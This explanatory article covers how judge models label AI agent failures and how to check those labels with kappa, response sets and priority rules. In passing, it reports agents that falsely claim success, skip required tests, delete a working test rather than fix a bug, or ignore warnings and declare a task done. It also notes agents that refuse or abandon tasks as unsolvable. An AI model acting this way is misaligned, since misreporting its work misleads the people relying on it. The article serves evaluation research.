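# Using a language model to sort AI failures into exclusive categories, and how to validate the results

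## How a judge model sorts failures into categories

Developers and outside testers measure a language model by the share of tasks it completes, reported as accuracy or, for agents (models that work through a task in several steps by calling tools), as a pass rate. These scores don't show why the other attempts failed. To investigate, researchers can have a second language model, the *judge*, read the *transcript* of each failed attempt, which is the full record, including the model's messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The judge assigns each failure to one category in a *failure taxonomy*, a fixed list of categories with definitions and rules for borderline cases. Researchers then compare the share of failures in each category across models.

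The reasons for failure can change what a pass rate means. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes agents built on nine models that attempted 71 hacking exercises. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several gave up on hard exercises, effectively stating in about 30% of their messages that the task was unsolvable as given. Two called a tool on fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required a tool call on every turn. These behaviors don't clearly show a lack of hacking skill, but they lower the pass rate just as a lack of skill would.

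That one exercise produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. Even at an hour each, one person would need about three working years to read them. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also says in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that AI tools let evaluators extend their review as agents work on longer tasks. Staff from both bodies have since helped write a guide to analyzing such transcripts, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues' *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (2026).

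### One pipeline, step by step

Vira and Harris (2026) give an example of the method in *Spatial Competence Benchmark*. Their benchmark has 22 tasks, divided into 285 subtasks ranging from listing the neighbours of a cell in a subdivided square to reshaping terrain so that rain collects in lakes of a required form. Nearly every answer is a structured object, such as a list of coordinates, and a *verifier*, here a deterministic program or a physics simulator, gives it a score between 0 and 1. Half of the tasks are pass or fail, and the other half allow partial credit. Vira and Harris ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 on all the tasks, once without tools and once with a Python interpreter and web search. Without tools, Gemini and GPT-5.2 tied at 57.6% and Sonnet reached 34.9%. Failure labels should help distinguish the tied models, since two models with the same score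 may fail in quite different ways.

The first step is to select every attempt that scored below 0.6. On a pass-or-fail task, this means every failure. On a task with partial credit, the cutoff is a choice about what counts as failing, so an answer that scores 0.55 gets a label and one that scores 0.65 does not, even though both have something wrong with them.

A judge, GPT-5.2-chat at a medium reasoning setting, then receives the original prompt for each selected attempt, along with the model's raw output, the verifier's output, a description of the task and, where the provider exposes it, the model's chain of thought. Google does not expose it for Gemini 3 Pro, which complicates any comparison between the models. The verifier has already determined that the attempt failed, so the judge only has to identify how.

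Vira and Harris call the description of the task a card. It specifies the intent of the task, the format of a valid answer, the constraints that the verifier checks, and tie-break rules for choosing between labels. The card they print is for a task on Delaunay triangulation. Given a set of points in the plane, the model must join them into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners, and must return the complete list of triangles. Whether a triangle belongs in the list depends on where all the other points are, so a triangle can look sensible beside its neighbours and still be wrong. The five labels, with the tie-breaks from this card, are as follows.

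| Label | General definition | Tie-break on the Delaunay card |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion/Forfeit | Declines the task, or returns an empty or placeholder answer | No triangle list that a program can parse |
| Trivialized/Misframed | Solves a different or easier problem and silently drops constraints | Wrong format, although the task framing is simple |
| Runaway Overthinking | Long reasoning that never yields a usable answer | Long but unstable output with mixed error signals |
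| Local-Only | Correct local logic, globally inconsistent solution | Sizeable sets of missing or extra triangles |
| Near-Miss | Mostly correct answer that fails a single check | Only isolated mismatched triangles |

The judge must choose exactly one label and reply in JSON, a plain-text data format, with three fields: the failure mode, a confidence score and a justification. In Vira and Harris's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to triangulate 28 points without tools. It returned a correctly formatted list of triangles, but the verifier compared it with the correct list and found many triangles missing and many that did not belong. The judge labeled the failure Local-Only, with confidence 0.90.

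Besides the tie-breaks, the card has a short section on verifier signals, where one line maps "failed, with many missing or extra triangles" directly to Local-Only. But the general definition of Local-Only requires the model's local logic to have been correct. A model that wrote down triangles at random would also produce many missing and extra ones, and the card would map that result to the same label. The judge may depart from the card when it has a summary of the model's reasoning. Still, for this task the label seems to describe how far off the answer was more than why the model failed.

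Another published case is near the boundary between Local-Only and Near-Miss. In a task called Two Segments, the model has to place two line segments in a square so that they cut it into a required set of polygons. It reasoned correctly about Euler's formula and tried several placements, but ended with a quadrilateral where the task called for a pentagon. Vira and Harris count this as Local-Only because each piece of the geometry was plausible but the overall tally of shapes was wrong. Someone else might argue for Near-Miss. Vira and Harris's example of a Near-Miss is a list of classifications that was correct except at one borderline position, but the definitions don't specify how many shapes can be wrong before an error is no longer "isolated".

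Vira and Harris require a single label per failure to make counts comparable across tasks and models, and they use the confidence score to flag cases where the evidence is ambiguous. The counts are comparable in the sense that each failure counts once, so the shares for every model add up to 100%. This doesn't settle what information is lost when an attempt fits two categories, or whether a stated confidence of 0.90 is meaningful.

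### What the labels led to

A model's *failure distribution* is the share of its failures in each category. Local-Only was the largest category for Sonnet and Gemini, while GPT-5.2 had a larger share of Evasion. In one example of Evasion, a model described a Delaunay subtask as computationally infeasible and returned an empty triangulation. If the labels are right, the tied models differed in how they failed.

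Access to tools affected the distribution of failures differently in each model. GPT-5.2's Evasion share fell from 68% to 44%, while its Local-Only share rose. Sonnet 4.5's Local-Only share also fell from 68% to 44%, while its Evasion share tripled. Gemini's distribution hardly changed. Vira and Harris conclude that tools can take over computation but cannot by themselves close the gap in satisfying global constraints. They make the same point in their abstract, where they state that locally plausible geometry dominates the failures.

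These percentages are shares of failures, and tools also change which attempts fail. If GPT-5.2 uses a Python library to solve a problem it used to give up on, there is one fewer evasion and every other category's share rises, even though no other attempt has changed. This effect alone probably doesn't explain the drop in evasions from 68% to 44%. GPT-5.2's mean score rose by 6.8 points with tools, the equivalent of about 19 subtasks. If every subtask is treated as pass or fail, there were roughly 121 failures without tools, 82 of them evasions. Removing 19 evasions would lower their share only to about 62%. By this rough estimate, other kinds of failure must also have become more numerous, which fits the reading that GPT-5.2 gave up less often and got more things wrong. Both the estimate and that reading assume that every label is correct.

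Vira and Harris report no check on the labels, such as a comparison with human labels, a second judge or a repeat run of the first. The judge is also closely related to one of the three models whose failures it sorted. Other benchmark papers report slightly more checking. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), two authors defined five failure modes after reading 30 failed attempts. GPT-5 then applied the definitions to 196 attempts, deciding on each failure mode separately, so an attempt could have several. One author reviewed 30 of those 196 attempts. For *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning over video streams, GPT-5.4 sorted failures using a different set of five labels, and the researchers had a Gemini model judge all the same failures again. Thirty attempts is a small sample, and two models may make the same mistake, but either check could have exposed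 a badly unstable labelling scheme.

### Two ways for a label to be good

Having a second judge repeat the work tests *reliability*, which is whether the same failure gets the same label from another rater or on another run. Readers of a failure chart usually care about a different property, *validity*. A label is valid if it names what made the attempt fail.

A judge can be highly repeatable without being informative. If it answered Local-Only every time, it would be perfectly repeatable, but we would learn nothing from its answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for a dental-hygiene chatbot, cites a less extreme case from earlier work, in which two small judges' scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with a human panel's.

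Even a high score against a set of trusted labels can mislead. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found this for a related task, in which the judge names the step that caused a failure instead of the kind of failure. One benchmark it examined includes 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text-based games. The benchmark's builders injected an error at one step of each run, and their procedure also caused the agent's recorded reasoning to stop at the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs. A rule that ignores the content of the reasoning and picks the last step that has any is therefore right 99.7% of the time.

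Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on these labels, and the resulting judges scored between 99.7% and 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao added task-related reasoning after the error without changing the error, the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points because they had come to depend on where the text stopped. GPT-4.1, which had no training on the labels, lost about four points.

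A judge model can assign categories based on surface features instead of the underlying cause of the failure. For example, it might label an empty answer as Evasion or a very long transcript as Overthinking.

When someone knows the true category of each failure, the most informative summary is a *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for every true category and a column for every label. Each cell gives the percentage of failures in that true category that the judge assigns that label. If 50 failures are truly Local-Only and the judge labels 40 of them Local-Only, 8 Near-Miss and 2 Evasion, the Local-Only row is 80%, 16% and 4%. A single accuracy figure would show that the judge mislabels one in five Local-Only failures. The row also shows which labels those failures get instead, and this determines which bars of a failure chart end up too tall.

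### Measuring agreement

Usually nobody knows the true categories, so researchers compare the judge's labels with a person's labels for the same failures. The obvious measure is the fraction of failures on which the two agree. But two raters who ignore the transcripts will still agree some of the time, and most of the time if they both choose one category very often.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement to be expected if each rater kept their own overall rate of using each label but applied the labels independently of the other. Then

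κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance and the denominator is the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. (A pair of raters who do worse than chance get a negative value.)

Take 100 failures, and let a judge and a human each answer yes or no to the question whether the failure is an Evasion.

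| | Human: yes | Human: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: yes** | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| **Judge: no** | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The judge and the human agree on 40 + 35 = 75 of the 100 failures, so p_o = 0.75. The judge says yes 55% of the time and the human 50% of the time, so by chance both would say yes on 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 of the failures and both would say no on 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225. Adding these gives p_e = 0.50, and κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50, which means they reached half of the possible agreement beyond chance. With five labels, the calculation is the same except that p_e is the sum of five products, one for each label.

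The correction for chance lowers the score most when a category is rare. If both raters instead say yes on 2 of the 100 failures, both say no on 88, and each says yes alone on 5, raw agreement rises to 0.90. But each rater now says no 93% of the time, so chance agreement is about 0.87 and kappa falls to 0.23. The raters agree on 2 of the 12 failures that at least one of them put in the category.

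Published figures show the same effect on a smaller scale. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, compared a model's yes-or-no assessments with those of one human annotator on 120 items and found 91.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.826. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports slightly lower agreement, 86%, for AI annotators working from raw transcripts, but a much lower kappa of 0.62. The kappas differ more because chance agreement was higher for the transcript annotators. Solving the formula for p_e gives about 0.63 for them and about 0.52 in the work of Li and colleagues.

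Kappa measures agreement between the judge model and a human rater without assuming that the human is correct, so it is a measure of reliability. High kappa is evidence of validity only to the extent that there is reason to think the human found the real cause of each failure.

### Judging answers and naming causes

These checks are still needed, although there is already much evidence that models make good judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* recounts that in early tests on general chat, strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on a harder job, deciding whether an agent operating a phone had completed its task. The best judge reached 90.9% accuracy, and the success rates it gave 24 agents correlated at 0.97 with those from human labels.

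These results measure a different ability from identifying the cause of a failure. To prefer one answer to another, a judge only has to detect some sign that one is worse. To mark an attempt as failed, it only has to detect that the end state is wrong. Either verdict can be correct even if the judge reached it for a bad reason, but when the judge has to name the cause, the reason is the answer and has to be correct. In a pipeline like Vira and Harris's, the verifier has already determined which attempts failed, which is the part the evidence shows judges do well.

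Several groups have measured how often models and people reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and clinicians explained their judgments of whether a chatbot's medical answers left out something important. In the 8,725 cases where the model and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission in 24.6%, partly overlapping omissions in 45.2% and entirely different ones in 30.2%. In one case about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician objected that the answer did not warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model cited missing advice on when to stop and on conditions such as preeclampsia. These percentages depend on GPT-5 Mini, which compared the explanations. The judge models were also barely better than chance at deciding whether an answer was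 incomplete, so many of the shared verdicts were probably coincidences.

The judges that Li and colleagues tested were often much better than that, but the gap remained for some of them. Each judge had to choose the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted error, and explain the choice. The researchers then measured how often the explanations for correct choices identified the actual error on a set of hard items. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified it in 91.7% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 44.4%. The samples were small, and the interval for the Gemini figure runs from 11% to 78%. The model that scored the explanations was also too strict, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. I would not rank judges on these numbers, and Li and colleagues also advise against it.

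*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between detecting faults and naming them. Mohammadi planted single faults of six known types in the runs of a scripted customer-support agent. A judge with 14 billion parameters, told to check every step, raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs and caught 86% of 300 faulty ones. When it had to name the type of fault, its macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that averages over the types and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels) was 0.61. Missed faults also lower this score, but nearly all of them were of one type, an invented promise in the reply. If the judge had correctly named every fault it caught, the score would have been about 0.88, so most of the shortfall comes from faults it caught but misnamed. The judge was a small model running on a single workstation. A frontier model may well name faults better,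 but its skill at catching them would not be evidence of that.

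## What a single forced label keeps and what it discards

Mohammadi planted exactly one fault in each faulty run, so each of those runs had a single right answer. Ordinary failures often involve several mistakes. For example, an agent may misunderstand its instructions and then make three other mistakes. Under a *forced single label*, each failure receives exactly one category even when several fit, so the judge has to choose which mistake to label.

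Allowing only one label per failure has advantages besides making the shares add up to 100%. A reader can multiply any share by the total to get the number of failures in that category. The judge can't avoid choosing by selecting most of the categories, and a human checker can mark its single answer right or wrong. A single label also suits the people who read the chart, since they usually want to know what to work on next and will have to choose a priority eventually.

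Categories are *mutually exclusive* only if their definitions leave no failure that fits two of them. Telling the judge to choose one label only limits what it writes down. Under the labels from Vira and Harris's spatial benchmark, for example, a model might drop a constraint early on (Trivialized/Misframed) and then reason at such length that it never gives a usable answer (Runaway Overthinking). The tally would include only one of these problems, even though both appear in the transcript. The share of failures with evidence for more than one category is the *co-occurrence rate*, which cannot be calculated from a chart of forced labels.

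### One transcript, four labels

Consider an invented agent with access to a company's order database. Its task is to compute the average delivery time for each of four warehouses, in working days, over all 3,200 orders. It must save the averages to a file and run a set of supplied tests before finishing. The run goes like this:

- At step 2 the agent plans to count calendar days, although the task asks for working days.
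- At step 5 it queries the database without asking for further pages. The tool returns the first 500 orders, which are not typical of the rest, and the agent treats them as the full set.
- At step 8 it saves the file and skips the tests.
- At step 9 it reports that the averages are complete and correct.

The verifier compares the file with the correct averages and marks the attempt as failed. If the taxonomy contains Misread Requirement, Tool Misuse, Skipped Verification and False Success Claim, all four labels fit, and four sensible rules for choosing one would each give a different answer.

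| Rule for choosing | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Misread Requirement | Counting calendar days was enough to spoil the averages, and it came first |
| Error nearest the verdict | False Success Claim | It was the agent's last mistake before the verifier ran |
| Fixed priority order, tool errors first | Tool Misuse | It is the first category on the list that matches |
| Easiest to repair | Skipped Verification | A few lines of code could block any final answer until the tests have run |

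Each rule is useful to someone. A team training the model would probably want to know about the misreading, while a team that maintains the software around the model could quickly fix the skipped tests. A company worried about misleading its customers might care most about the false report. If judges are told only to "choose the main cause", two of them could understand the transcript equally well and still disagree because they are using different rules.

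The usual test for causation can't identify which error caused the failure. Under this counterfactual test, which lawyers call the but-for test, an error caused the failure if the attempt would have succeeded without it. Without the misreading, the agent would have counted working days but still averaged the wrong 500 orders, so the file would still have been wrong. Without the tool error, it would have fetched every page but still counted calendar days, so the file would also have been wrong. By this test, neither error was a cause, because each was enough to make the attempt fail. The averages would have been right only if both errors had been corrected.

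This also shows that "earliest decisive error" needs a careful definition. In the table, it means the first error that would have been enough on its own to make the run fail. If it instead meant the first error whose correction would have saved the run, neither the misreading nor the tool error would qualify.

The skipped tests are harder to assess. If the agent had run them, it might have noticed and fixed both mistakes, which would make skipping them a cause. But this is a guess about how the agent would have responded to failing tests. The false report was clearly not a cause, since an honest final message would have left the same wrong file in place, though a user might consider it the worst of the four failures.

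In other cases, the counterfactual test finds more than one cause. Suppose the example had no tool error and the agent would have responded properly to a failed software test. The run would then have succeeded if the agent had either read the requirement correctly or run the software tests. Both errors pass the counterfactual test, which doesn't rank them. To assign one label, the taxonomy's designer has to add a rule, and the choice of rule depends on what the chart is for.

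### When the order of the categories decides the result

A fixed priority order is the easiest rule to apply consistently, and there are real data on how much it can matter. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, studied how well three small Polish-language models use tools when their weights are stored at lower and lower precision, from 8 bits per weight down to 2. Prejzner used no judge model to sort the failures. The verifier attaches tags to each failed run, such as "wrong final answer" or "wrong tool order", and a short program converts the tags into one label by stopping at the first match:

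1. A wrong final answer makes the failure an arithmetic failure, whatever other tags it carries.
2. Otherwise, a tag for malformed output makes it a protocol failure.
3. Otherwise, a missing answer, a wrong tool order or an unexpected tool call makes it a "tool fixation" failure.

The model PLLuM failed 140 times across all six precisions on the 25 tasks that Prejzner classified. The program labeled 130 of these failures as arithmetic, which suggests that the model can't do arithmetic. But only 39 of the 140 matched a single category. In 90 of the 140, a wrong answer occurred together with fixation tags, mostly because the model had called its tools in the wrong order. Testing the categories in reverse order would change the label of 101 failures (72%). The following two charts, derived from Prejzner's counts, show the same failures.

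| Category | Order as run | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 130 | 35 |
| Protocol | 6 | 5 |
| Tool fixation | 4 | 100 |

The 101 relabelled failures are exactly the ones that matched more than one category (140 − 39). Reversing the order always changes the label of such a failure, because the matching category that came first now comes last. The share of labels that change on reversal therefore equals the co-occurrence rate, and an evaluator who has stored every matching category can compute it without relabelling.

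Reliable labeling doesn't stop the chart from depending on the order of the rules. Prejzner reproduced the published counts exactly by rewriting the rules from their description, but reversing their order still reverses the chart.

Prejzner instead described PLLuM by counting tags, which needs no order. At 8 bits, PLLuM's failures had 74 tags for content, such as wrong values or wrong calls, and 29 for format. The largest of the three models, with 11 billion parameters, had 15 content tags and 43 format tags. Prejzner concluded that PLLuM gets the task wrong while mostly keeping to the required format. This is vaguer than "PLLuM fails at arithmetic", but it is true under either order.

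However, a failure that fits two categories doesn't always have two causes. In a 7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, 18 of 21 failures carried both protocol and fixation tags, and Prejzner traced the pattern largely to one defect. When a task needed a third tool, the model tended to write the tool's name in a field meant for a general instruction to call a tool. The parser rejected the step, which produced a protocol tag. The tool then never ran, and the missing required call produced a fixation tag.

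Prejzner could test this explanation because the benchmark includes an optional repair step that rewrites such malformed calls. In one group of six runs that had all failed this way, the repair turned five into passes. The sample is tiny, with only three distinct prompts, but the repair actually carried out the counterfactual test, and the result supports the protocol label. A single label describes failures like these better than a count of all matching labels, which would make one bug look like two problems.

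### What happens to the denominator

Researchers can keep more than one label in several ways, and each changes the denominator of the percentages. Suppose a model has 100 failures. Of these, 40 involve only a misread requirement, 20 involve only tool misuse, and 40 involve both.

| Counting method | Misread | Tool misuse | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, Misread has priority | 80% | 20% | 100 failures |
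| One label, Tool Misuse has priority | 40% | 60% | 100 failures |
| All labels, as shares of failures | 80% | 60% | 100 failures; the shares sum to 140% |
| All labels, as shares of assignments | 57% | 43% | 140 labels |
| Fractional labels | 60% | 40% | 100 failures |
| "Unclear" when both fit | 40% | 20% | 100 failures, 40 of them unclear |
| The same, with unclear cases dropped | 67% | 33% | 60 failures |

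Misreading accounts for anything from 40% to 80% of the chart, although nobody has changed their mind about a single transcript.

Shares of failures are the simplest to interpret when several labels are allowed: 80% of failures involved a misreading. Their only awkwardness is that they don't sum to 100%, so they don't belong in a pie chart or a stacked bar. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, chose shares of assignments instead. UniACE runs seven agent benchmarks through the same software, and its judge gives each failed run one or more of six categories. If N_c is the number of times the judge assigned category c, the reported share is

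P_c = N_c / (sum of N over all six categories)

Reasoning Deficit made up 52.1% of the labels for Gemini 3 Flash. Zhu and colleagues state that this is a share of labels, not of failed runs. Multiplying it by the average number of labels per failed run gives the share of failed runs that involved poor reasoning. That share would be 52% if every failed run received one label, and 78% if the average was 1.5 labels.

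The relation between a fault's share of assignments and the share of failures that involve it can differ between models, so comparing models by share of assignments is risky. For example, if every failure of one model involves a misreading and two other faults, misreading has a 33% share of assignments. If a second model misreads the task in half of its failures and never has more than one fault at a time, the share is 50%. A chart of these shares makes the second model look more prone to misreading, although its failures involve misreading half as often. UniACE's categories seem likely to produce such overlaps, because an agent that reasons badly may continue until it reaches the 20-step limit, which qualifies the run for both Reasoning Deficit and Iteration Limit Exceeded.

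As a compromise, the judge can name one primary label and also mark every other failure it finds. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of ARIA, a controller that decides when a cheap model should consult a stronger one. A Gemini model judged more than 1,600 failed runs using a taxonomy of 14 failure modes. On a set of software-repair tasks, when the cheap model worked alone, the primary label was verification failure in 86% of cases, meaning that the agent had not properly checked its work. Under ARIA that share fell to 34%, and the largest category, at 58%, was ignored input, meaning that the cheap model received advice and did not act on it.

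The additional labels show that verification failures remained common in all conditions, which suggests that advice reduced the cheap model's careless checking less than the primary labels alone imply. People who read a sample of the transcripts found runs in which the advisor warned that the work was off track, and the cheap model received the warning, changed nothing and declared the task done. Such runs seem to fit both verification failure and ignored advice, a category that only applies when there is an advisor. At least part of the fall in primary labels of verification failure, from 86% to 34%, is therefore probably due to runs like these being labeled as ignored advice instead.

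The people who checked the labels agreed with the judge's primary label on 35 of 40 runs (87.5%). They agreed on all ten runs from the cheap model alone but on only seven of ten from ARIA, the condition of most interest, though with ten runs each this difference could easily be chance. Sowietzki and colleagues do not treat the labels as showing what caused the failures. Their failure chart also covers only failed runs with usable transcripts. The other failed runs, mostly crashes on a benchmark of terminal tasks, still count against the success rate.

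*Fractional labels* count each failure once but split that count among the categories that fit. The shares sum to 100%, and no priority order is needed. However, very different situations can produce the same number. A category with 60 clear cases scores 60, and so does one with 20 clear cases and a half share in 80 others. An equal split also assumes that the faults contributed equally. A judge could supply weights instead, but someone would then have to validate them.

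"Other" should mean that the cause is known but the taxonomy has no place for it, and a large share of "other" suggests that the list needs revising. "Unclear" should mean that the transcript doesn't settle the matter. If both stay in the denominator, the share of each named category becomes a minimum. In the example, misreading accounts for at least 40% of failures and at most 80%, the same two figures that the opposite priority orders gave. If an evaluator drops the unclear cases, the shares sum to 100% again, but misreading's resulting 67% share describes all the failures only if the unclear ones would have divided in the same way as the clear ones. That is a strong assumption, because the unclear cases were set aside for being different. The five labels in the spatial benchmark include neither "other" nor "unclear", so its judge has to choose a named cause even when none fits or the transcript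 doesn't settle the matter.

### What a forced choice hides from validation

Forcing one label also makes it harder to check the judge's labels against human labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one answer. It uses ratings of properties such as toxicity, not failure categories, but the problem has the same structure.

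They distinguish two ways of asking. Under *forced choice*, a rater selects one option. Under *response set* elicitation, the rater selects every option that seems reasonable. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, or both. Let θ be the list of proportions of raters who hold each response set, and let O be the list of proportions who give each forced answer. Leaving aside careless mistakes, for which the full model has a further term, the two are related by

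O = Fθ

where F is a table giving the probability that a rater with a certain response set picks each option. For a rater who accepts only yes, the probability of answering yes is 1. For a rater who accepts both, F describes how that rater breaks the tie.

Suppose that 60% of raters answer yes and 40% answer no. The raters may be sharply divided, with 60% accepting only yes and 40% accepting only no. Or 20% may accept only yes and 80% may accept both, with half of this larger group answering yes when forced to choose. In the second case everyone accepts yes and most people also accept no, but the forced answers are the same as in the first. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves that even if raters never make careless mistakes, θ can be recovered from O only when the options cover every possible response set. For a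 yes-or-no question, adding a third option that means "both" is enough.

Failure taxonomies are much further from this condition. Five labels allow 2⁵ − 1 = 31 different response sets, and the shares of the five labels can't determine the proportions of all 31 sets. Human annotators can easily tick all the labels that fit, which avoids an unwieldy taxonomy of 31 labels.

In validation, agreement on forced labels depends on both whether the judge interprets failures as people do and whether it breaks ties as they do. Suppose a person and a judge both find that an attempt fits Local-Only and Near-Miss. If the person always chooses Near-Miss in such cases and the judge always chooses Local-Only, they will disagree every time despite interpreting the attempts the same way. They could also agree by luck if they interpret an attempt differently but share a tie-breaking habit.

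The earlier version illustrates this with online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One of the possible answers combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". The researchers didn't know how many of the people who gave this answer would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried several values. If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched 61% of the human decisions about which comments to suppress, and Mistral Small matched 6%. If 40% would have, Sonnet matched 42% and Mistral Small matched all of them. The recorded human ratings were the same throughout, and choosing a model by the conventional measure of agreement would have meant choosing Sonnet every time. The 40% is an assumption and may be far too high, but forced-choice data could not rule it out.

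In simulations, ordinary agreement measures were least dependable when people and judges broke ties in opposite directions. Careless mistakes by the human raters had less effect on the choice of judge, probably because they lower every judge's score similarly. Forced choice also underestimated how common a property was, compared with response sets. A failure category that usually appears alongside others should be undercounted too, since it is counted only when it is chosen over them.

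The final version of Guerdan and colleagues' paper extends the experiments to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed as much as 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. The typical gap was smaller, but collecting response sets for a validation sample takes relatively little work. Annotators can tick every label that fits and then say which they would put first, so this works even when the published chart will show one label per failure.

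### How death certificates settle on one cause

Public health statisticians have faced this problem for much longer. A death certificate often lists several conditions, but a country's mortality table should count each death once. According to the World Health Organization's page *Cause of death*, the World Health Assembly adopted rules for selecting a single cause from each certificate to standardize the data.

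They select the *underlying cause*, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. The doctor records this chain on the certificate, writing each condition above the one that led to it. If a patient died of internal bleeding due to cirrhosis, which was due to hepatitis B, the table counts a death from hepatitis B. This is the "earliest decisive error" rule applied to medicine, and its purpose is to identify what to prevent, since preventing the hepatitis would have prevented everything that followed.

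Applying the rule consistently takes detailed instructions. Under the US CDC's *Instructions for Classification of Underlying and Multiple Causes of Death* (2021), if the death certificate reports only one cause, the coder uses it. If it reports more, the coder identifies the originating cause using a General Principle or one of three selection rules. In some circumstances the coder then replaces that cause with another that is more suitable for the statistics, so the underlying cause is partly a convention designed to make the statistics useful. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide*, which accompanies the current international classification of diseases, divides the search for the starting point alone into eight steps. Judge prompts that ask for "the main cause" tend not to include such instructions.

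Even with good rules, recording a single cause of death leaves out contributing conditions. Diabetes and high blood pressure contribute to many deaths that began with something else, and a table of underlying causes doesn't count them in those cases. The most information is lost for very old people. Someone of 95 may die with dementia, severe weight loss and failing mobility, and the table will show only the dementia. As more people live long enough to die with several illnesses, a single cause explains less of what happened. Statistical agencies therefore added multiple-cause statistics, which count every condition on the certificate, and both manuals cover multiple-cause coding as well as how to select the underlying cause.

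Evaluators could copy this arrangement by publishing a primary label chosen under a written rule and storing every other label that fits, so that anyone who dislikes the rule can apply a different one. But the coders work from a certificate on which a doctor has already stated which condition led to which. A transcript records only the order of events, so the judge has to work out the causal chain before it can apply a rule for choosing one link.

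## How far judges and people agree on the labels

If two people separately label the same sample of failures, an evaluator can calculate kappa between the two people as well as between the judge and the people. Both matter because the judge has no single human label to match in categories where the people disagree.

### Harbor-Index: from one-sentence descriptions to 5,898 labels

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its labeling in unusual detail. The team ran agents on dozens of benchmarks and wanted to know why GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail on the hard tasks.

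To develop a list of categories, the researchers had a Claude model read a varied sample of failed attempts and write one sentence on the root cause of each, for example that the agent had deleted a working test when it should have fixed the bug. They clustered these sentences, merged near-duplicates and wrote definitions. Two separate panels of three annotators then labeled 182 other failures, answering yes or no for each of 18 candidate categories and citing evidence from the transcript.

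The kappa between the two panels, pooled over all the categories, was 0.66. Shi and colleagues kept the twelve categories that had a kappa of at least 0.5 on their own and dropped the other six. The first panel had never used three of those six. When one rater never uses a category, its kappa is exactly zero, because the observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance. If the second panel used such a category on 4 of the 182 failures, the panels would agree on 98% of the failures and still have a kappa of 0.

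A category can go unused for a harmless reason. One of the three unused categories, Premature Termination, is for agents that announce their next action and stop before taking it. Another category on the list, Plan Over Implementation, has almost the same definition, so the first panel may have put all such cases there.

To test a judge, the researchers needed one reference answer for each failure and category. They counted a category as applying if any annotator in either panel had marked it. This rule includes faults that most annotators missed, but it also includes every label that an annotator applied by mistake.

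The union also makes the judge's score hard to compare with the human one. Suppose both panels mark a category on the same 20 of the 182 failures, and each panel marks it on 8 more that the other does not. The kappa between the panels is then 0.66, the same as the study's pooled figure. The union contains 36 failures, and the kappa between either panel and the union is 0.85. Shi and colleagues treat 0.66 as the ceiling for the judge, but in this example people score well above that against the same reference. The 0.85 is too high, since each panel helped to create the reference. A third panel that did not help to create it would give a fair comparison.

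The judge had more information than the annotators, including the verifier's code and a reference solution. It had to cite evidence for each category it assigned, and could assign up to three of the 12 remaining categories or none. The labels are therefore not exclusive, although the definitions contain many priority rules. For example, the judge can assign Unverified Claim, for agents that finish without checking their work, only after ruling out nine other categories.

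Shi and colleagues rewrote the definitions over 14 rounds as they compared the judge's labels with the reference labels. Changing one definition at a time worked best. When they tightened False Success Claim while also changing an unrelated definition, cases tended to move into Unverified Claim. Longer instructions could lower agreement. The judge reached a kappa of 0.48 on Agent Timeout with a short definition, but with an elaborate instruction to rank timeouts above other categories, it never chose Agent Timeout and kappa fell to 0. An agent's error log often contains an explicit timeout message, so a few lines of code might identify timeouts better than the judge did with either version.

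They also tried asking the judge a separate yes-or-no question about each category. This took 12 times as many calls and did worse than a single call listing all the categories. Their explanation is that a judge can keep answering no when it sees one category at a time, while a list makes it compare the categories and pushes it to choose. The finding doesn't support forcing a single label, since the judge could still choose several categories from the list.

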